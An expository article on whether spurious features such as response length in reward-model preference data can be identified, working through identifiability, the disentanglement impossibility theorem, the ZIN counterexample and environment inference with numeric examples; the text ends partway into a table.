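# Can spurious features be identified without labels, environments or a stated intention?

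## What makes a feature spurious, and what it would take to tell

A spurious feature, in machine learning, is a property that helps a model predict the labels in its training data but that the model's developers do not want it to use. Bell and Wang (2026), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, recount the standard example, a classifier that sorts photographs of cows from photographs of camels. Most of the cows stand in pasture and most of the camels in desert, so the classifier can do well on the colour of the ground alone, and it then takes a cow on sand for a camel. The animal's shape would be a genuine feature, a property on which the developers mean the output to depend. (Other names for it in the literature are invariant, core, causal and bias-free.)

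Everyone agrees which feature is spurious in that example. It is harder to tell when two properties tend to occur together, people care about only one of them, and nothing in the data shows which. This problem comes up constantly with reward models, which turn human judgments into a number used to train AI systems. Response length is one of the most studied cases.

### Preference data and reward models

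To build a reward model, a developer collects preference data, which consists of pairs of responses to the same prompt, each pair labeled with the response an annotator chose. The reward model is usually a language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single score for a prompt and response. The developer then trains a chatbot to produce responses that score highly. This procedure, called reinforcement learning from human feedback, passes any fault in the score on to the chatbot.

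The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons that dates from 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two responses, then

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)}+e^{r(B)}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(A)-r(B))}}$$

If two responses have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being chosen. A one-point lead raises the higher-scoring response's chance to 73%, and a two-point lead raises it to 88%. Training adjusts the model to make the annotators' choices as probable as possible by minimising the average of −log P over all pairs, where P is the probability the formula assigns to the response the annotator chose.

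The formula uses only the difference between scores. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook on the method, shows that adding the same constant to every score changes nothing, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, accordingly treats a reward model as a proxy rather than a measuring device. The formula also leaves out the reason for a choice. Suppose annotators choose the longer response in 60 pairs out of 100. A reward model that uses only length and scores the longer response 0.41 higher has an average loss of 0.673, compared with 0.693 for pure guessing. The gain is small, but the model will learn to use length wherever it still helps predict the choice after everything else the model has learned.

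Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, trained reward models on three preference datasets and found that scores correlated with length at 0.72 on WebGPT (open questions, with human labels), 0.55 on Stack (technical questions, with upvotes as labels) and 0.67 on RLCD (dialogues with machine-made labels). Reinforcement learning against these models lengthened the outputs every time, on WebGPT from 100 to 230 tokens (word fragments). The researchers then replaced the learned reward with one based only on closeness to a target length. Language models acting as annotators preferred the resulting responses to the starting model's 56% of the time on WebGPT, compared with 58% for the learned reward, and 64% of the time on RLCD, compared with 63%. Singhal and colleagues warn that these annotators may favour length too.

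Later results are less uniform. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models on school arithmetic and found a length bias in all of them, but in different directions. An older model favoured verbose answers, while several newer ones, whose developers had curated the training data against verbosity, penalised them and even scored some short wrong answers above long correct ones. In *PIKA* (2025), a synthetic dataset built with a reward model as the judge, the chosen response is on average only 7.5% longer than the rejected one, and the longest of five candidates wins for 30.8% of prompts, compared with 20% by chance. Length is therefore suspected of being spurious, but the evidence varies with the dataset and the year. Singhal and colleagues themselves acknowledge that rewarding length may be legitimate, since a longer answer can carry more information.

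### Two accounts of one table

Whether data could ever show that a feature is spurious is a question of identifiability. Something is identifiable if the distribution of the observed data, together with stated assumptions, determines it uniquely. This definition assumes unlimited data, so when something is not identifiable, collecting more data of the same kind does not help. Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees*, add the usual qualification, "up to certain indeterminacies". The arbitrary constant in Bradley–Terry scores is a harmless example of such an indeterminacy.

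In an invented example of a failure that matters, someone inspects 100 responses and notes whether each has headings and whether it cites a source.

| | Cites a source | Cites none |
|---|---|---|
| Has headings | 40 | 10 |
| No headings | 10 | 40 |

Perhaps the writer tosses a coin to decide whether to use headings, then cites a source in 80% of the responses with headings and 20% of those without. Or perhaps the writer tosses the coin to decide whether to cite a source, then adds headings to 80% of the responses with a citation and 20% of those without. Both accounts predict exactly these proportions, here and in any larger sample, so they are observationally equivalent. A third account, in which neither feature affects the other, fits as well. Half of the responses come from careful writers, who include each feature about 89% of the time, and the rest come from careless writers, who include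 each about 11% of the time.

The accounts make different predictions only when somebody intervenes. If an editor forbids headings, the first account predicts that the number of responses with citations falls from 50 in 100 to 20 in 100, while the other two predict no change.

Researchers draw such accounts as causal graphs, diagrams with an arrow from each variable to every variable it directly affects. The first account is headings → citation, and the second is citation → headings. In the third, both arrows start from carefulness, a latent factor, meaning an unobserved variable that gives rise to the observed text. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) explains that, in general, probabilities can only narrow the possibilities to a class of graphs that imply the same pattern of dependence. With three variables, X → Y → Z, X ← Y ← Z and X ← Y → Z all imply that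 X and Z are correlated and that the correlation vanishes once Y is known, so no amount of data on X, Y and Z can distinguish them.

If the order of the variables in time is known and there are no hidden common causes, then under some technical conditions the probabilities determine the causal graph. Preference data only partly meet these conditions. In WebGPT, the responses existed before the annotators chose between them, so the choice cannot have caused their length. The two datasets look alike, but in RLCD the order is reversed. RLCD fixes in advance which response will count as worse, for instance by adding an instruction to be unhelpful to that response's prompt, and then generates the text. Hidden common causes are hard to rule out in any dataset. For example, the writer's knowledge probably affects both the length of an answer and its correctness, and an ordinary preference record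 includes neither the knowledge nor the correctness.

### Which labels are missing

Preference data are labeled, since every pair comes with a choice. For spurious features, "without labels" means that nothing marks length or any other property as one the learner should ignore. Data with no labels at all, such as a set of responses that nobody has compared, raise the earlier question of whether anyone can recover the underlying factors (length, correctness, tone) separately.

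Much of the theory concerns what kind of side information, meaning anything beyond the inputs and their labels, is enough to identify spurious features, and how much of it is needed. One kind is the environment, a part of the data collected under one set of conditions. Spurious correlations may be stronger or weaker in one environment than in another. Bell and Wang describe a model for detecting pneumonia in chest X-rays from three American hospitals. The model had learned to use a metal token that technicians place on the patient, in the corner of the image, because its position differed slightly between hospitals. Anyone who knows which hospital each scan came from can check whether a pattern holds in all three. If nobody recorded the environments, an auxiliary variable, such as the date or source of each example, may help to reveal them.

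A group label is more specific, because it marks each example with both its class and the value of a named spurious feature. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, 95% of the people with blond hair are women, so a classifier of hair colour tends to use gender. Group labels such as "blond man" and "blond woman" let a developer measure or rebalance each group. But someone must identify gender as the feature to ignore before creating these labels, so they cannot be used to discover it.

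An intervention changes one feature while holding the others fixed, and observes the result. In a causal graph, this means deleting the arrows that point into the chosen variable and setting its value from outside, as a randomised drug trial does when a coin flip, rather than the patient's education or insurance, decides who takes the drug. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (Joshi, Pan and He, 2022) applies the idea to text. Replacing the film title "Titanic" with another in a review leaves the sentiment unchanged, while deleting the word "not" may flip it. To test length, Fein and colleagues had a language model expand correct arithmetic solutions from an average of 171 words to 477, and compared the scores. Holding everything else fixed is hard in practice, because adding 300 words inevitably adds content too.

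### Four meanings of "spurious"

Statisticians agree that a correlation is spurious if it arises by chance or from a common cause rather than from a causal link. Machine learning researchers seldom use this definition. Bell and Wang read 287 papers on the subject and found that only 12 described spuriousness in causal terms. The rest used one or more of four working criteria or gave no definition.

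| A model should use only correlations that… | Papers (of 287) | What one has to settle first |
|---|---|---|
| generalize to unseen data | 126 | which future data matter |
| are relevant to the task | 104 | what exactly the task is |
| do no social or ethical harm | 80 | which harms count |
| a human would use for the same task | 53 | how humans do the task |

These criteria conflict on whether length is spurious. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), another textbook, notes that a labeler may prefer a longer response because it appears more helpful, so a reward model that favours length has learned a human habit and passes the test of human-likeness. Relevance depends on the prompt. Padding an arithmetic solution doesn't make it more correct, which is why Fein and colleagues chose arithmetic for their test, but an open question about history may deserve a longer answer. Generalizability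 depends on the data. Singhal and colleagues found that the preferred response was more often the longer one in all three of their datasets, which makes the correlation look stable, but a model that learned it there would go wrong on data curated against verbosity. On harm, *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) found that winning responses to clinical questions were systematically longer but no better on the qualities that bear on patient safety, so a score that rewards length in that setting could do damage.

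The statistician's definition gives an awkward fifth answer. If annotators pick a response because it is longer, length is a cause of the label, so the correlation is not spurious, even in the clinic.

Joshi and colleagues separate features that are irrelevant to the label, such as the film title, from features that are necessary but not sufficient, such as "not", which even a perfect reader must interpret along with the words around it. Length is plausibly necessary but not sufficient for many prompts. A seven-step procedure can't be explained in four words, but a long answer may still fail to explain it. A method that removed all information about length would therefore remove something relevant to the score. Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022), in *Spurious Features Everywhere*, call a proper definition difficult and base theirs on the classifier's behaviour. A bird feeder that often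 appears with hummingbirds is only a correlated feature. It becomes spurious when a classifier learns the correlation, and harmful when a picture of a feeder with no bird is enough to make the classifier answer "hummingbird". By this definition, a feature in one dataset can be spurious for one model and not for another.

Bell and Wang conclude that spuriousness is rarely a property of the data and more often reflects what developers or users want. For a reward model, this suggests a working definition of a spurious feature as a property that predicts the label but that the people who commissioned the model do not intend the score to depend on. Under this definition, a claim such as "length is spurious" depends on three separate questions.

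Counting is enough to answer questions about what the data contain, such as whether longer responses win more often than shorter ones, and by how much.

Annotators might choose long responses for their length or for the detail that tends to come with it, and both habits could produce the same counts. Determining whether length or detail causes the choice requires an intervention, or assumptions strong enough to substitute for one.

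The intended construct is what the annotators were meant to judge, such as helpfulness or correctness. It depends on the instructions and purposes of whoever asked for the labels, and annotators can be influenced by things nobody meant them to count. Fein and colleagues had to specify their intended construct before they could call any of their reward models biased. They required that verbosity make no difference to the score when correctness is held fixed, which is weaker than requiring scores to ignore length altogether. They present this requirement as a normative target that they chose.

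## Proof that unlabeled data cannot separate the underlying factors

Before developers can ask which features of a response are spurious, they have to identify the features. They can measure length by counting words, but they have no comparable way to measure flattery or false confidence. Ideally, an algorithm would find such properties by itself in a large collection of responses that no annotator has compared. Researchers call this goal unsupervised disentanglement. The algorithm receives only inputs and turns each one into a short list of numbers, called a representation. The representation is disentangled if changing one underlying factor, such as tone, changes only one number on the list. A developer could then work out which number tracks flattery and drop it.

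Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2019) proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that no algorithm can separate the underlying factors of arbitrary data using unlabeled examples alone. The journal version, *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), has the same theorem and proof. In both papers, a generator turns latent factors z = (z₁, …, z_d), drawn from a probability distribution, into an observation x, such as an image or a text. The algorithm receives any number of examples of x but never z.

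### Two factors rotated by 45 degrees

Suppose responses vary in length and in warmth of tone, and that the two factors, z₁ and z₂, are independent and follow the standard normal distribution (the bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1). A response has 200 + 50z₁ words and a warmth of 5 + z₂ on some scale. Now define two new factors:

$$a = \frac{z_1 - z_2}{\sqrt 2}, \qquad b = \frac{z_1 + z_2}{\sqrt 2}$$

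This rotates the axes by 45 degrees. Each new factor has variance ½ + ½ = 1, and their covariance is ½ − ½ = 0. Jointly normal variables with zero covariance are independent, so a and b have the same joint distribution as z₁ and z₂. In terms of the new factors, a response has 200 + 35.4a + 35.4b words and a warmth of 5 − 0.71a + 0.71b.

Both accounts generate the same responses with the same frequencies. In the original account, length and warmth are the basic factors. In the rotated account, the basic factors are "long and cold" (a) and "long and warm" (b), and length is derived from them. "Long and cold" sounds like an odd factor only because people already have separate words for length and warmth, and nothing in the data favours those words.

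The difference matters to a developer who wants to remove length. If the algorithm has returned a and b, dropping a leaves b, which still has a correlation of 0.71 with length. This removes only half the variance in length, and it also removes half the variance in warmth.

Statisticians met this problem long before machine learning, in factor analysis, which explains many measurements by a few hidden variables. *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* (Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti, 2023) explains it by counting equations and unknowns. If the data are normally distributed, their means and covariances determine the distribution completely. With two factors and two measurements, there are two variances and one covariance to fit, but the matrix that mixes the factors has four entries, so the data cannot determine them all.

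If the mixing is linear and the independent factors are not normal, unlabeled data can separate them. For example, two independent factors that are uniform between −1 and 1 fill a square. Rotating the square by 45 degrees gives a diamond, and at the diamond's right-hand corner the vertical coordinate can only be zero, so the rotated coordinates are no longer independent. Independent component analysis (ICA), a family of methods for recovering independent sources from their mixtures, uses this fact. Real factors are rarely exactly normal, but that alone does not make them separable when the mixing can be nonlinear.

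### The theorem and its proof

That hope fails once the mixing can be nonlinear. The theorem of Locatello and colleagues assumes at least two factors, which are independent and have a density, so that p(z) = p(z₁) × … × p(z_d). There are then infinitely many one-to-one maps f, from the set of possible factor values onto itself, such that

$$\frac{\partial f_i(u)}{\partial u_j} \neq 0 \ \text{ for all } i, j \text{ and almost every } u, \qquad P(z \le u) = P(f(z) \le u) \ \text{ for all } u.$$

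The condition on the derivatives means that a small change in any old factor changes every new factor. The paper calls this "completely entangled". The condition on the probabilities means that the new factors have the same joint distribution as the old ones, so they are independent too.

The proof converts arbitrary factors into normally distributed ones, rotates them, and converts them back to their original distributions. For example, two factors might be uniform between 0 and 1, and a response might have factor values (0.9, 0.5).

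1. Replace each factor by its percentile, g_i(u_i) = P(z_i ≤ u_i). The results are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. The example is already in this form, so it stays at (0.9, 0.5).
2. Replace each percentile by the value that stands at that percentile of the standard normal distribution. Call this map h. The example becomes (1.28, 0).
3. Multiply by an orthogonal matrix A, meaning a rotation or reflection, that has no zero entries. Standard normal factors stay independent and standard normal, as in the worked case above. The 45-degree rotation gives (0.91, 0.91).
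4. Turn the normal values back into percentiles, which gives (0.82, 0.82).
5. Turn the percentiles back into values on the original scale, which in this example changes nothing.

The complete map is

$$f(u) = g^{-1}\big(h^{-1}(A\,h(g(u)))\big).$$

Each step is one-to-one and the last two restore the original distribution, so f is one-to-one and preserves that distribution. By the chain rule, the derivative of the i-th new factor with respect to the j-th old one is the matrix entry A_ij multiplied and divided by nonzero slopes, so it is nonzero because A has no zero entries. For example, raising only the second factor from 0.5 to 0.9 moves the new factors from (0.82, 0.82) to (0.50, 0.97).

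There are infinitely many such maps because infinitely many matrices are suitable. With two factors, any rotation works unless its angle is a multiple of 90 degrees. For more factors, Locatello and colleagues give a method that produces a different matrix for every number between 0 and 0.5.

### Why every method fails for one of two models

Suppose the true model generates x from factors z. For any invertible function f, a second model can have factors ẑ = f(z) and a generator that applies the inverse of f, then the original generator. Both models give x the same distribution, so unlabeled data cannot show which is correct.

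An algorithm that receives only examples of x computes the same representation under both models. If that representation is disentangled with respect to z, then changing one factor of the rival model changes every dimension of the representation, so it is entangled with respect to ẑ. The representation can therefore be disentangled for at most one of the two models. As with any failure of identifiability, more unlabeled data does not help. In supervised learning, by contrast, simple methods such as nearest-neighbour classification approach the best possible accuracy as labeled examples accumulate, as Locatello and colleagues note in *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020).

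An algorithm that recovers the true factors therefore succeeds because its inductive bias, a built-in preference for some of the equally good solutions, suits the data, whether by luck or by judgment. Locatello and colleagues also trained more than 14,000 models to see how well the biases of existing methods help them recover the factors.

### The earlier result on nonlinear mixing

Hyvärinen and Pajunen proved in *Nonlinear independent component analysis* (1999) that if nothing limits the mixing function, there are infinitely many ways to write the data as a mixture of independent factors. Their proof generalises a construction by the statistician Georges Darmois from the early 1950s, which is simple enough to carry out by hand.

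Suppose we record each response's length and the number of factual claims it makes, treating both as continuous. Longer responses usually make more claims, so the two are correlated. We can score each response by its percentile for length, and separately by its percentile for claims among responses of the same length. At every length, the claims score is spread evenly between 0 and 1, so it is independent of length. Together, the two scores determine the response's length and number of claims, so they can serve as independent factors. We could instead start with the percentile for claims and then rank length among responses with equally many claims, which gives a different pair of independent factors for the same data.

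*Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables* (2018) points out the absurd consequence that any observed variable could pass for an independent component. *Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?* (2021) adds that the construction yields independent components even when the true factors were dependent, so finding independent components is no evidence that they are the true factors. *The Incomplete Rosetta Stone Problem* (Gresele, Rubenstein and colleagues, 2019) reviews the proof and notes that any volume-preserving rearrangement of the unit cube turns one set of uniform factors into another, so there are endless alternatives. The result still stands, and *Foundations of Independent Component Analysis* (2026) calls the unrestricted nonlinear model "never identifiable".

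Hyvärinen and colleagues regard the 2019 theorem as a slight variation on Darmois. Locatello and colleagues acknowledge the older work and claim as their main novelty an explicit construction of two sets of factors that are completely entangled with each other. This closes a gap, because many solutions could exist that each differ from the truth in only a few factors, and the theorem guarantees one that mixes all of them. The theorem was also timely, because many disentanglement methods used variational autoencoders, neural networks that compress each input into a few numbers and reconstruct it from them. These usually assume normally distributed factors, as Hyvärinen and colleagues point out, so they run into the oldest form of the rotation problem.

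### What the theorem assumes

The theorem covers only independent factors, although the paper suggests that a similar result holds for dependent ones. This matters for preference data, since the length of a response and the number of facts in it are unlikely to be independent. The theorem also requires factors with a density, which excludes yes-or-no properties such as having headings. Those properties are still ambiguous, but less so. Suppose half of all responses have headings and, independently, half cite a source. Then "has headings" and "has both or neither" are also independent properties, each true of half of all responses, and they describe each response as completely as the original pair.

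A more important assumption is that the generator can be anything. Locatello and colleagues stress that real generators may have structure that a suitable inductive bias could exploit, so the task may still be possible in practice. To succeed, a method must favour a particular set of solutions, and those solutions must be the true ones for the data. The second condition can't be checked from the inputs alone.

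Some mathematicians have studied how far the generator must be restricted before the factors can be identified. Hyvärinen and Pajunen showed that with two factors and a generator that preserves angles locally, the solution is unique up to a rotation, given some further assumptions. According to Hyvärinen and colleagues, the stronger requirement that the generator's matrix of derivatives be orthogonal everywhere allows only linear maps, which excludes the cases of interest. A useful restriction must be strong enough to identify the factors but weak enough to allow nonlinear maps. It is hard to see how anyone would establish that the process of turning a writer's knowledge and intentions into text satisfies such a restriction.

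### How a little extra information helps

The alternative is to leave the generator unrestricted and add information about the examples, such as an auxiliary variable that changes how the factors are distributed. In the length and warmth example, suppose the responses come from two websites. The variance of z₁, the length factor, is 1 on the first site and 4 on the second, while warmth has variance 1 on both. The covariance of the rotated factors a and b is half the difference between the variances of z₁ and z₂, so it is 0 on the first site and 1.5 on the second. The data therefore now rule out an account in which a and b are independent factors on both sites.

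Ruling out every nonlinear rival model requires more variation than this. Hyvärinen and colleagues sketch a proof for data that come in known segments. A nonlinear generator stretches some regions of the factor space and squeezes others, which adds an unknown term to the log-probability of each observation. This term is the same in every segment, so subtracting one segment's log-probability from another's removes it. This leaves a set of linear equations linking the true factors to those of any rival model. If there are more segments than factors, and the segments differ enough, the rival's factors must match the true ones, apart from their order and a separate transformation of each. The simplest models recover only the squares of the factors, so an unusually long response looks the same as an unusually short one.

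Pairs of observations that share some factors provide another kind of information. Compare two responses of the same length, one of average warmth and one warmer, with factor values (1, 0) and (1, 1). Only warmth changes in the original account, but in the rotated account the values go from (0.71, 0.71) to (0, 1.41), so both change. Over many pairs of this kind, choosing the account in which fewer factors change would select the original, without anyone having to say that the shared factor is length.

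Gresele and colleagues proved a version of this for two views of the same factors, such as two instruments that record the same brain activity. Each view has its own unknown, invertible generator, and random noise alters each factor separately in at least one view. Their method trains a classifier to tell true pairs from mismatched ones. The classifier can only succeed by using what the two views share, and because its score is a sum with one term for each component it learns, each component must correspond to a single factor. If one view is free of noise, the method recovers the factors themselves, up to a separate transformation of each. If both views are noisy, it recovers the noisy version of the factors in each view.

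The proof requires the two views to be "sufficiently distinct", which roughly means that the distribution of the noisy factor must change in enough different ways as the true factor changes. Normal noise with constant variance does not meet this condition, because changing the true factor then only shifts the noisy factor's distribution.

In *Enforcing and Discovering Structure in Machine Learning*, Locatello (2021) found that labeling 0.01% to 0.5% of the examples, even imprecisely, was enough to train and select disentangled representations on seven datasets. But these labels give the values of the factors, so someone must already know which factors to label.

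### Are two responses to one prompt such a pair?

Preference data come in pairs, but the pairs usually don't provide what these theorems need. Two responses to the same prompt share the topic, the difficulty of the question and often the model that wrote them, but these shared factors come mostly from the prompt. The properties that a developer might suspect of being spurious, such as length, tone and confidence, typically all differ between the two responses at once.

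Suppose, as in the rotation example, that length and warmth are independent and normal, and that each response in a pair draws its own values. Rotating the factors of both responses by 45 degrees leaves the distribution of pairs unchanged, so pairs rule out no more than single responses do. The same is true if the prompt pulls both responses toward a common length and warmth, provided the pull is equally strong for both factors and the remaining variation is normal.

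If the variation is not normal, the theorem of Gresele and colleagues might apply, with the prompt's demands as the shared factors and each response as a noisy rendering of them. The noise would then have to act on each factor separately, which is doubtful for language models, since a model that lacks the relevant knowledge may give an answer that is both wrong and padded. The prompt could instead serve as an auxiliary variable, because some prompts call for a wide range of lengths and others do not. This requires length and correctness to be independent among the responses to any one prompt, and a difference in knowledge between two writers would break this condition too. Pairs in which somebody has deliberately changed one property and kept the rest are closer to what the theorems describe, but ordinary preference data do not consist of such pairs.

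Even when all the conditions hold, the recovered factors have no names or particular order. Someone must inspect them to find out that one is length and another is correctness, then decide which ones the score should depend on.

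## Proof that preference labels do not settle which feature is genuine

Even if a developer solves this problem and can measure every property of a response separately, including length and correctness, preference labels do not settle which features are genuine. The previous theorem does not show this, because its algorithms never receive labels. A developer might therefore hope that labels reveal the genuine features, for instance because annotators follow those features more reliably than the others.

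Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022), in *ZIN*, proved that labels are not enough to identify the genuine features. They study classification, where each input has its own label, using data from several environments that nobody recorded. They note that the literature has no single definition of an invariant feature, and they use the term for the direct causes of the label, because the probability of the label given those causes stays the same when somebody intervenes on any other variable. A feature that merely accompanies the label can stop doing so.

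### One table from two opposite processes

The counterexample has two yes-or-no features, X₁ and X₂, and a yes-or-no label Y, which is "yes" in half of the examples.

| | Share of examples |
|---|---|
| Both features agree with the label | 0.6375 |
| Only X₁ agrees | 0.1125 |
| Only X₂ agrees | 0.2125 |
| Neither agrees | 0.0375 |

X₁ therefore agrees with the label in 75% of examples and X₂ in 85%.

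In one process that produces these numbers, X₁ is genuine and X₂ is spurious. X₁ is a coin toss, and the label equals X₁ with probability 0.75. X₂ then copies the label with probability 0.8 in one environment and 0.9 in the other. Each environment supplies half of the data, so X₂ matches the label with an average probability of 0.85, whether or not X₁ does. Both features match the label in 0.75 × 0.85 = 0.6375 of examples, only X₁ in 0.75 × 0.15 = 0.1125, only X₂ in 0.25 × 0.85 = 0.2125, and neither in 0.25 × 0.15 = 0.0375.

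In the opposite process, the coin toss sets X₂, the label takes the value of X₂ with probability 0.85, and X₁ copies the label with probability 0.8 in one environment and 0.7 in the other, which averages 0.75. Multiplying the probabilities gives the same four numbers, but now X₂ is genuine and X₁ is spurious.

A learning method that receives only X₁, X₂ and Y gets the same data from both processes, so it returns the same model. Whichever features that model uses, it relies on a spurious feature in at least one of the two cases. The processes can be distinguished if the environments are kept separate. If X₁ is genuine, it agrees with the label in 75% of examples in both environments, while X₂ agrees in 80% in the first and 90% in the second. If X₂ is genuine, it agrees in 85% in both, while X₁ agrees in 80% in the first and 70% in the second.

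### The general theorem

The problem is not limited to the numbers chosen for the counterexample. Theorem 1 of Lin and colleagues covers any distribution of inputs and labels that comes from a mixture of environments, with genuine features X_v and spurious features X_s. It requires only that the spurious features and the label have a nonzero joint distribution. Under that condition, there is a rival set of genuine features that includes at least one member of X_s and, together with random noise, generates exactly the same inputs and labels.

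The proof rests on the fact that a joint probability can be factored in any order:

$$P(X_v, X_s, Y) = P(X_v)\,P(Y \mid X_v)\,P(X_s \mid X_v, Y) = P(X_s)\,P(Y \mid X_s)\,P(X_v \mid X_s, Y)$$

The middle expression describes a process that starts with the genuine feature, and the right-hand expression describes one that starts with the spurious feature. The proof turns the right-hand expression into a causal account by building the data step by step. The example here uses the numbers from the table, with X₂ as the old spurious feature.

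1. Draw X₂ from its own distribution, and call it the genuine feature of the rival account.
2. Draw a random number between 0 and 1, and give the label the value at that percentile among examples with the same X₂. When X₂ is "yes", 15% of labels are "no", so a number up to 0.15 makes the label "no" and a higher one makes it "yes".
3. Draw another random number and choose X₁ in the same way, among examples with the same X₂ and the same label. In the table, X₁ agrees with the label in 75% of cases whatever X₂ is.
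4. Assemble the input from the two features exactly as before, so that every image or text stays the same.

This runs Darmois's percentile construction in reverse. The random numbers stand for everything else that might influence the label or the feature.

When there are several genuine features, the rival account in the proof treats one of them as an effect of the label and the rest, together with the spurious features, as causes. It may therefore be right about most of the genuine features.

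### Three accounts of the same preference data

In the counterexample the spurious feature copies the label, but in preference datasets such as WebGPT the responses came before the choice. The argument can still apply to such data if something hidden comes before both, as in the following invented example, which reuses the numbers above.

Each pair has a first and a second response, in random order. X₁ is +1 if the first response is more correct and −1 if the second is. X₂ is +1 if the first response is longer and −1 if the second is. Y is +1 if the annotator chooses the first response and −1 otherwise. Suppose there are no ties and someone has checked correctness, so all three values are recorded.

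**Account A.** Overall quality depends largely on correctness, and the more correct response is the better one in 75% of pairs. The better response is also longer in 85% of pairs, perhaps because writers elaborate on answers they think are good, but its length does not make it better. Nobody records quality, but the annotator judges it accurately and the label records that judgement.

In Account B, length largely determines quality, perhaps because a longer response covers more of the question. The longer response is better in 85% of pairs. The better response is also more correct in 75% of pairs, perhaps because writers check the facts in answers they think are good. The annotator again judges quality accurately, but here correctness is the by-product of quality.

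**Account C.** Hidden quality plays no part. The more correct response happens to be the longer one in 67.5% of pairs, and annotators weigh both features:

$$\log \frac{P(Y=+1)}{P(Y=-1)} = 1.10\,X_1 + 1.73\,X_2$$

If one response is both more correct and longer, its log-odds of being preferred are 2.83, and it is preferred 94.4% of the time. If one response is more correct and the other is longer, the longer one has log-odds of 0.64 (1.735 − 1.099 before rounding) and is preferred 65.4% of the time.

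| The annotator chose the response that was… | Account A | Account B | Account C | Pairs in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| more correct and longer | 0.75 × 0.85 | 0.85 × 0.75 | 0.675 × 0.944 | 6,375 |
| more correct but shorter | 0.75 × 0.15 | 0.15 × 0.75 | 0.325 × 0.346 | 1,125 |
| less correct but longer | 0.25 × 0.85 | 0.85 × 0.25 | 0.325 × 0.654 | 2,125 |
| less correct and shorter | 0.25 × 0.15 | 0.15 × 0.25 | 0.675 × 0.056 | 375 |

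All three accounts give the same table, apart from rounding in the column for Account C. The weights in Account C come from the other two accounts, since 1.10 is the logarithm of 0.75/0.25 and 1.73 is the logarithm of 0.85/0.15. In Accounts A and B the two features are independent once quality is known, so their contributions to the log-odds of the label add up. The formula is the best prediction of the label under every account, but it describes how annotators decide only under Account C.

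The formula also has the Bradley–Terry form, with 1.10 X₁ + 1.73 X₂ as the difference between the two scores. A reward model trained on enough of these pairs would learn these weights whichever account is true. If Account A is true, the model gives length more weight than correctness, although length has no effect on any annotator's choice. A chatbot trained on the score would then lengthen its answers without making annotators more likely to choose them. The accounts make different predictions only when somebody edits a response.

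Collecting more pairs does not solve this problem. In *Selective Tie Learning*, Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026) discuss how it also persists in direct preference optimisation, a method that trains the chatbot on the pairs without a separate reward model. They assume that preferences depend only on "core" features and identify two ways training can still pick up spurious ones. Winners may differ from losers in the spurious features on average, and spurious differences may correlate with core differences. Both occur in Account A, because the longer response wins 85% of the time and the more correct response is usually the longer one. Both are properties of the distribution, so more comparisons from the same source do not remove them. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* reports a similar pattern in experiments.

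In this 2026 paper, baseline reward models improved only marginally as preference queries rose from 200 to 2,000, and the paper attributes the limited improvement to growing reliance on spurious features.

Moya and colleagues take the division into core and spurious features as given. A defender of Account B could run the same analysis with "core" and "spurious" swapped.

Defining a genuine feature as a direct cause also does not determine which construct was intended. Under Account C, length would count as genuine even if the developer had asked annotators to judge only correctness.

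### Whether a rival account is plausible

The theorem guarantees that a rival account exists, but not that it is likely. Account B is hard to believe for arithmetic, where a wrong answer is bad however long it is. It is easier to believe for brainstorming, where a longer list may well be better. These judgements may be sound, but they depend on knowledge of arithmetic and brainstorming, since the table would be the same in both cases.

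Some data do count against particular accounts. Suppose annotators weigh the features as in Account C, but the more correct response is the longer one in exactly half of the pairs, so the two features are independent overall. In 100 pairs, the annotators choose a response that is more correct and longer about 47.2 times, more correct but shorter 17.3 times, less correct but longer 32.7 times, and less correct and shorter 2.8 times. The features are dependent among the chosen responses. A shorter chosen response is usually the more correct one, because shorter responses rarely win without being more correct.

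Accounts A and B cannot produce this pattern. In both, the features are connected through quality, so if each predicts the label, they must also be correlated with each other. The more correct response wins 64.5% of these pairs and the longer one wins 79.9%. At those rates, under either account, the more correct response would be the longer one in 58.7% of pairs instead of 50%.

Even so, Theorem 1 gives a rival causal explanation of these data, in which length causes quality, and correctness depends on both. The better response would have to be the more correct one in 59% of pairs where it is also longer and in 86% of pairs where it is shorter. Quality would then raise correctness, length would lower it, and the two effects would cancel exactly. Researchers who infer causes from data usually assume that such cancellations do not happen, an assumption called faithfulness.

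Faithfulness also counts against Account C in the original table, where the features are independent among pairs with the same label. Account C produces this independence only if the more correct response is the longer one in exactly 67.5% of pairs, whereas Accounts A and B produce it automatically. Under faithfulness, the data can therefore distinguish C from A and B. They cannot distinguish A from B, because the chain from correctness through quality to length implies the same pattern of dependence as the reverse chain. A developer deciding whether to remove length or correctness needs to know which of A and B is true.

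### Guessing the environments

Recorded environments would have distinguished the two processes in the counterexample, so an algorithm might try to reconstruct the environments. *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning* (Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel, 2021) proposed such a method, EIIL. It first trains an ordinary model, called the reference model. It then divides the examples into two groups so that, for the same reference model output, the labels differ as much as possible between the groups. Finally, it trains a new model that may use only features whose relationship with the label is the same in both groups.

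Proposition 1 of the paper covers the ideal case, in which the reference model uses only the spurious feature. The best division then puts the examples where that feature agrees with the label in one group and the examples where it disagrees in the other. A "yes" on the feature always comes with a "yes" label in the first group and never does in the second, so the average gap between the groups is 1, the largest possible. Because the feature's relation to the label reverses between the groups, the final model learns to ignore it. Creager and colleagues calculate a gap of only 0.1 for environments in which the spurious feature agrees with the label 80% and 90% of the time.

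Applied to the 10,000 invented pairs, the procedure gives opposite answers for different reference models.

| The reference model uses | Group 1 | Group 2 | What then looks stable |
|---|---|---|---|
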